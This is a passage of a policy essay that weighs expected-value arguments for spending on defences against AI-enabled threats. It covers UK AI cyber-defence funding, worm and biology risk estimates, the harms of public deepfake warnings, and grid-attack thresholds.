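The British government announced new defences alongside the NCSC's warning. Martin reports £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. If the warning is right, AI raises this by a tenth, and the defences prevent a tenth of the increase for three years, they would save £441 million. On these assumptions, the £130 million is worth spending even if the warning is probably wrong, as long as its chance of being right is above about 29%. The defences would also cover their cost if AI changed nothing, provided they cut ordinary losses by 0.3% over the same three years.

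Severe threats can justify precautions at far lower probabilities. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worms would cause an extra $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year if AI spread the necessary skills. Even if the chance of that were one in ten, a measure that prevented a tenth of the damage would be worth $10 million to $100 million a year. In the biology panel's figures, the rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. Even if AI's true effect were a fifth as large, there would still be at least 240.

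A public warning about elections can itself do harm. Suppose 40 million voters hear that deepfakes are everywhere and 1% of them, or 400,000 people, stop believing genuine news. If a fake would mislead 100,000 people and has a 10% chance of appearing, the expected number misled is 10,000. The warning would do more harm than the fake, even if the fake were certain to appear. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the hit rate matters so much more for public warnings. A less public measure, such as an agreement between broadcasters and fact-checkers on how to respond to a late fake, avoids most of that harm.

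The calculation is easy to abuse, because a large enough loss can justify spending on almost anything. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, an attack on the American power grid would have to leave some 100 million people without electricity for about a week to count as catastrophic. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption that any known cyberattack on a grid has caused. The size of the loss can't show whether additional money should go to protecting the grid, software repairs or laboratory security without a defensible estimate of how likely such an attack is.
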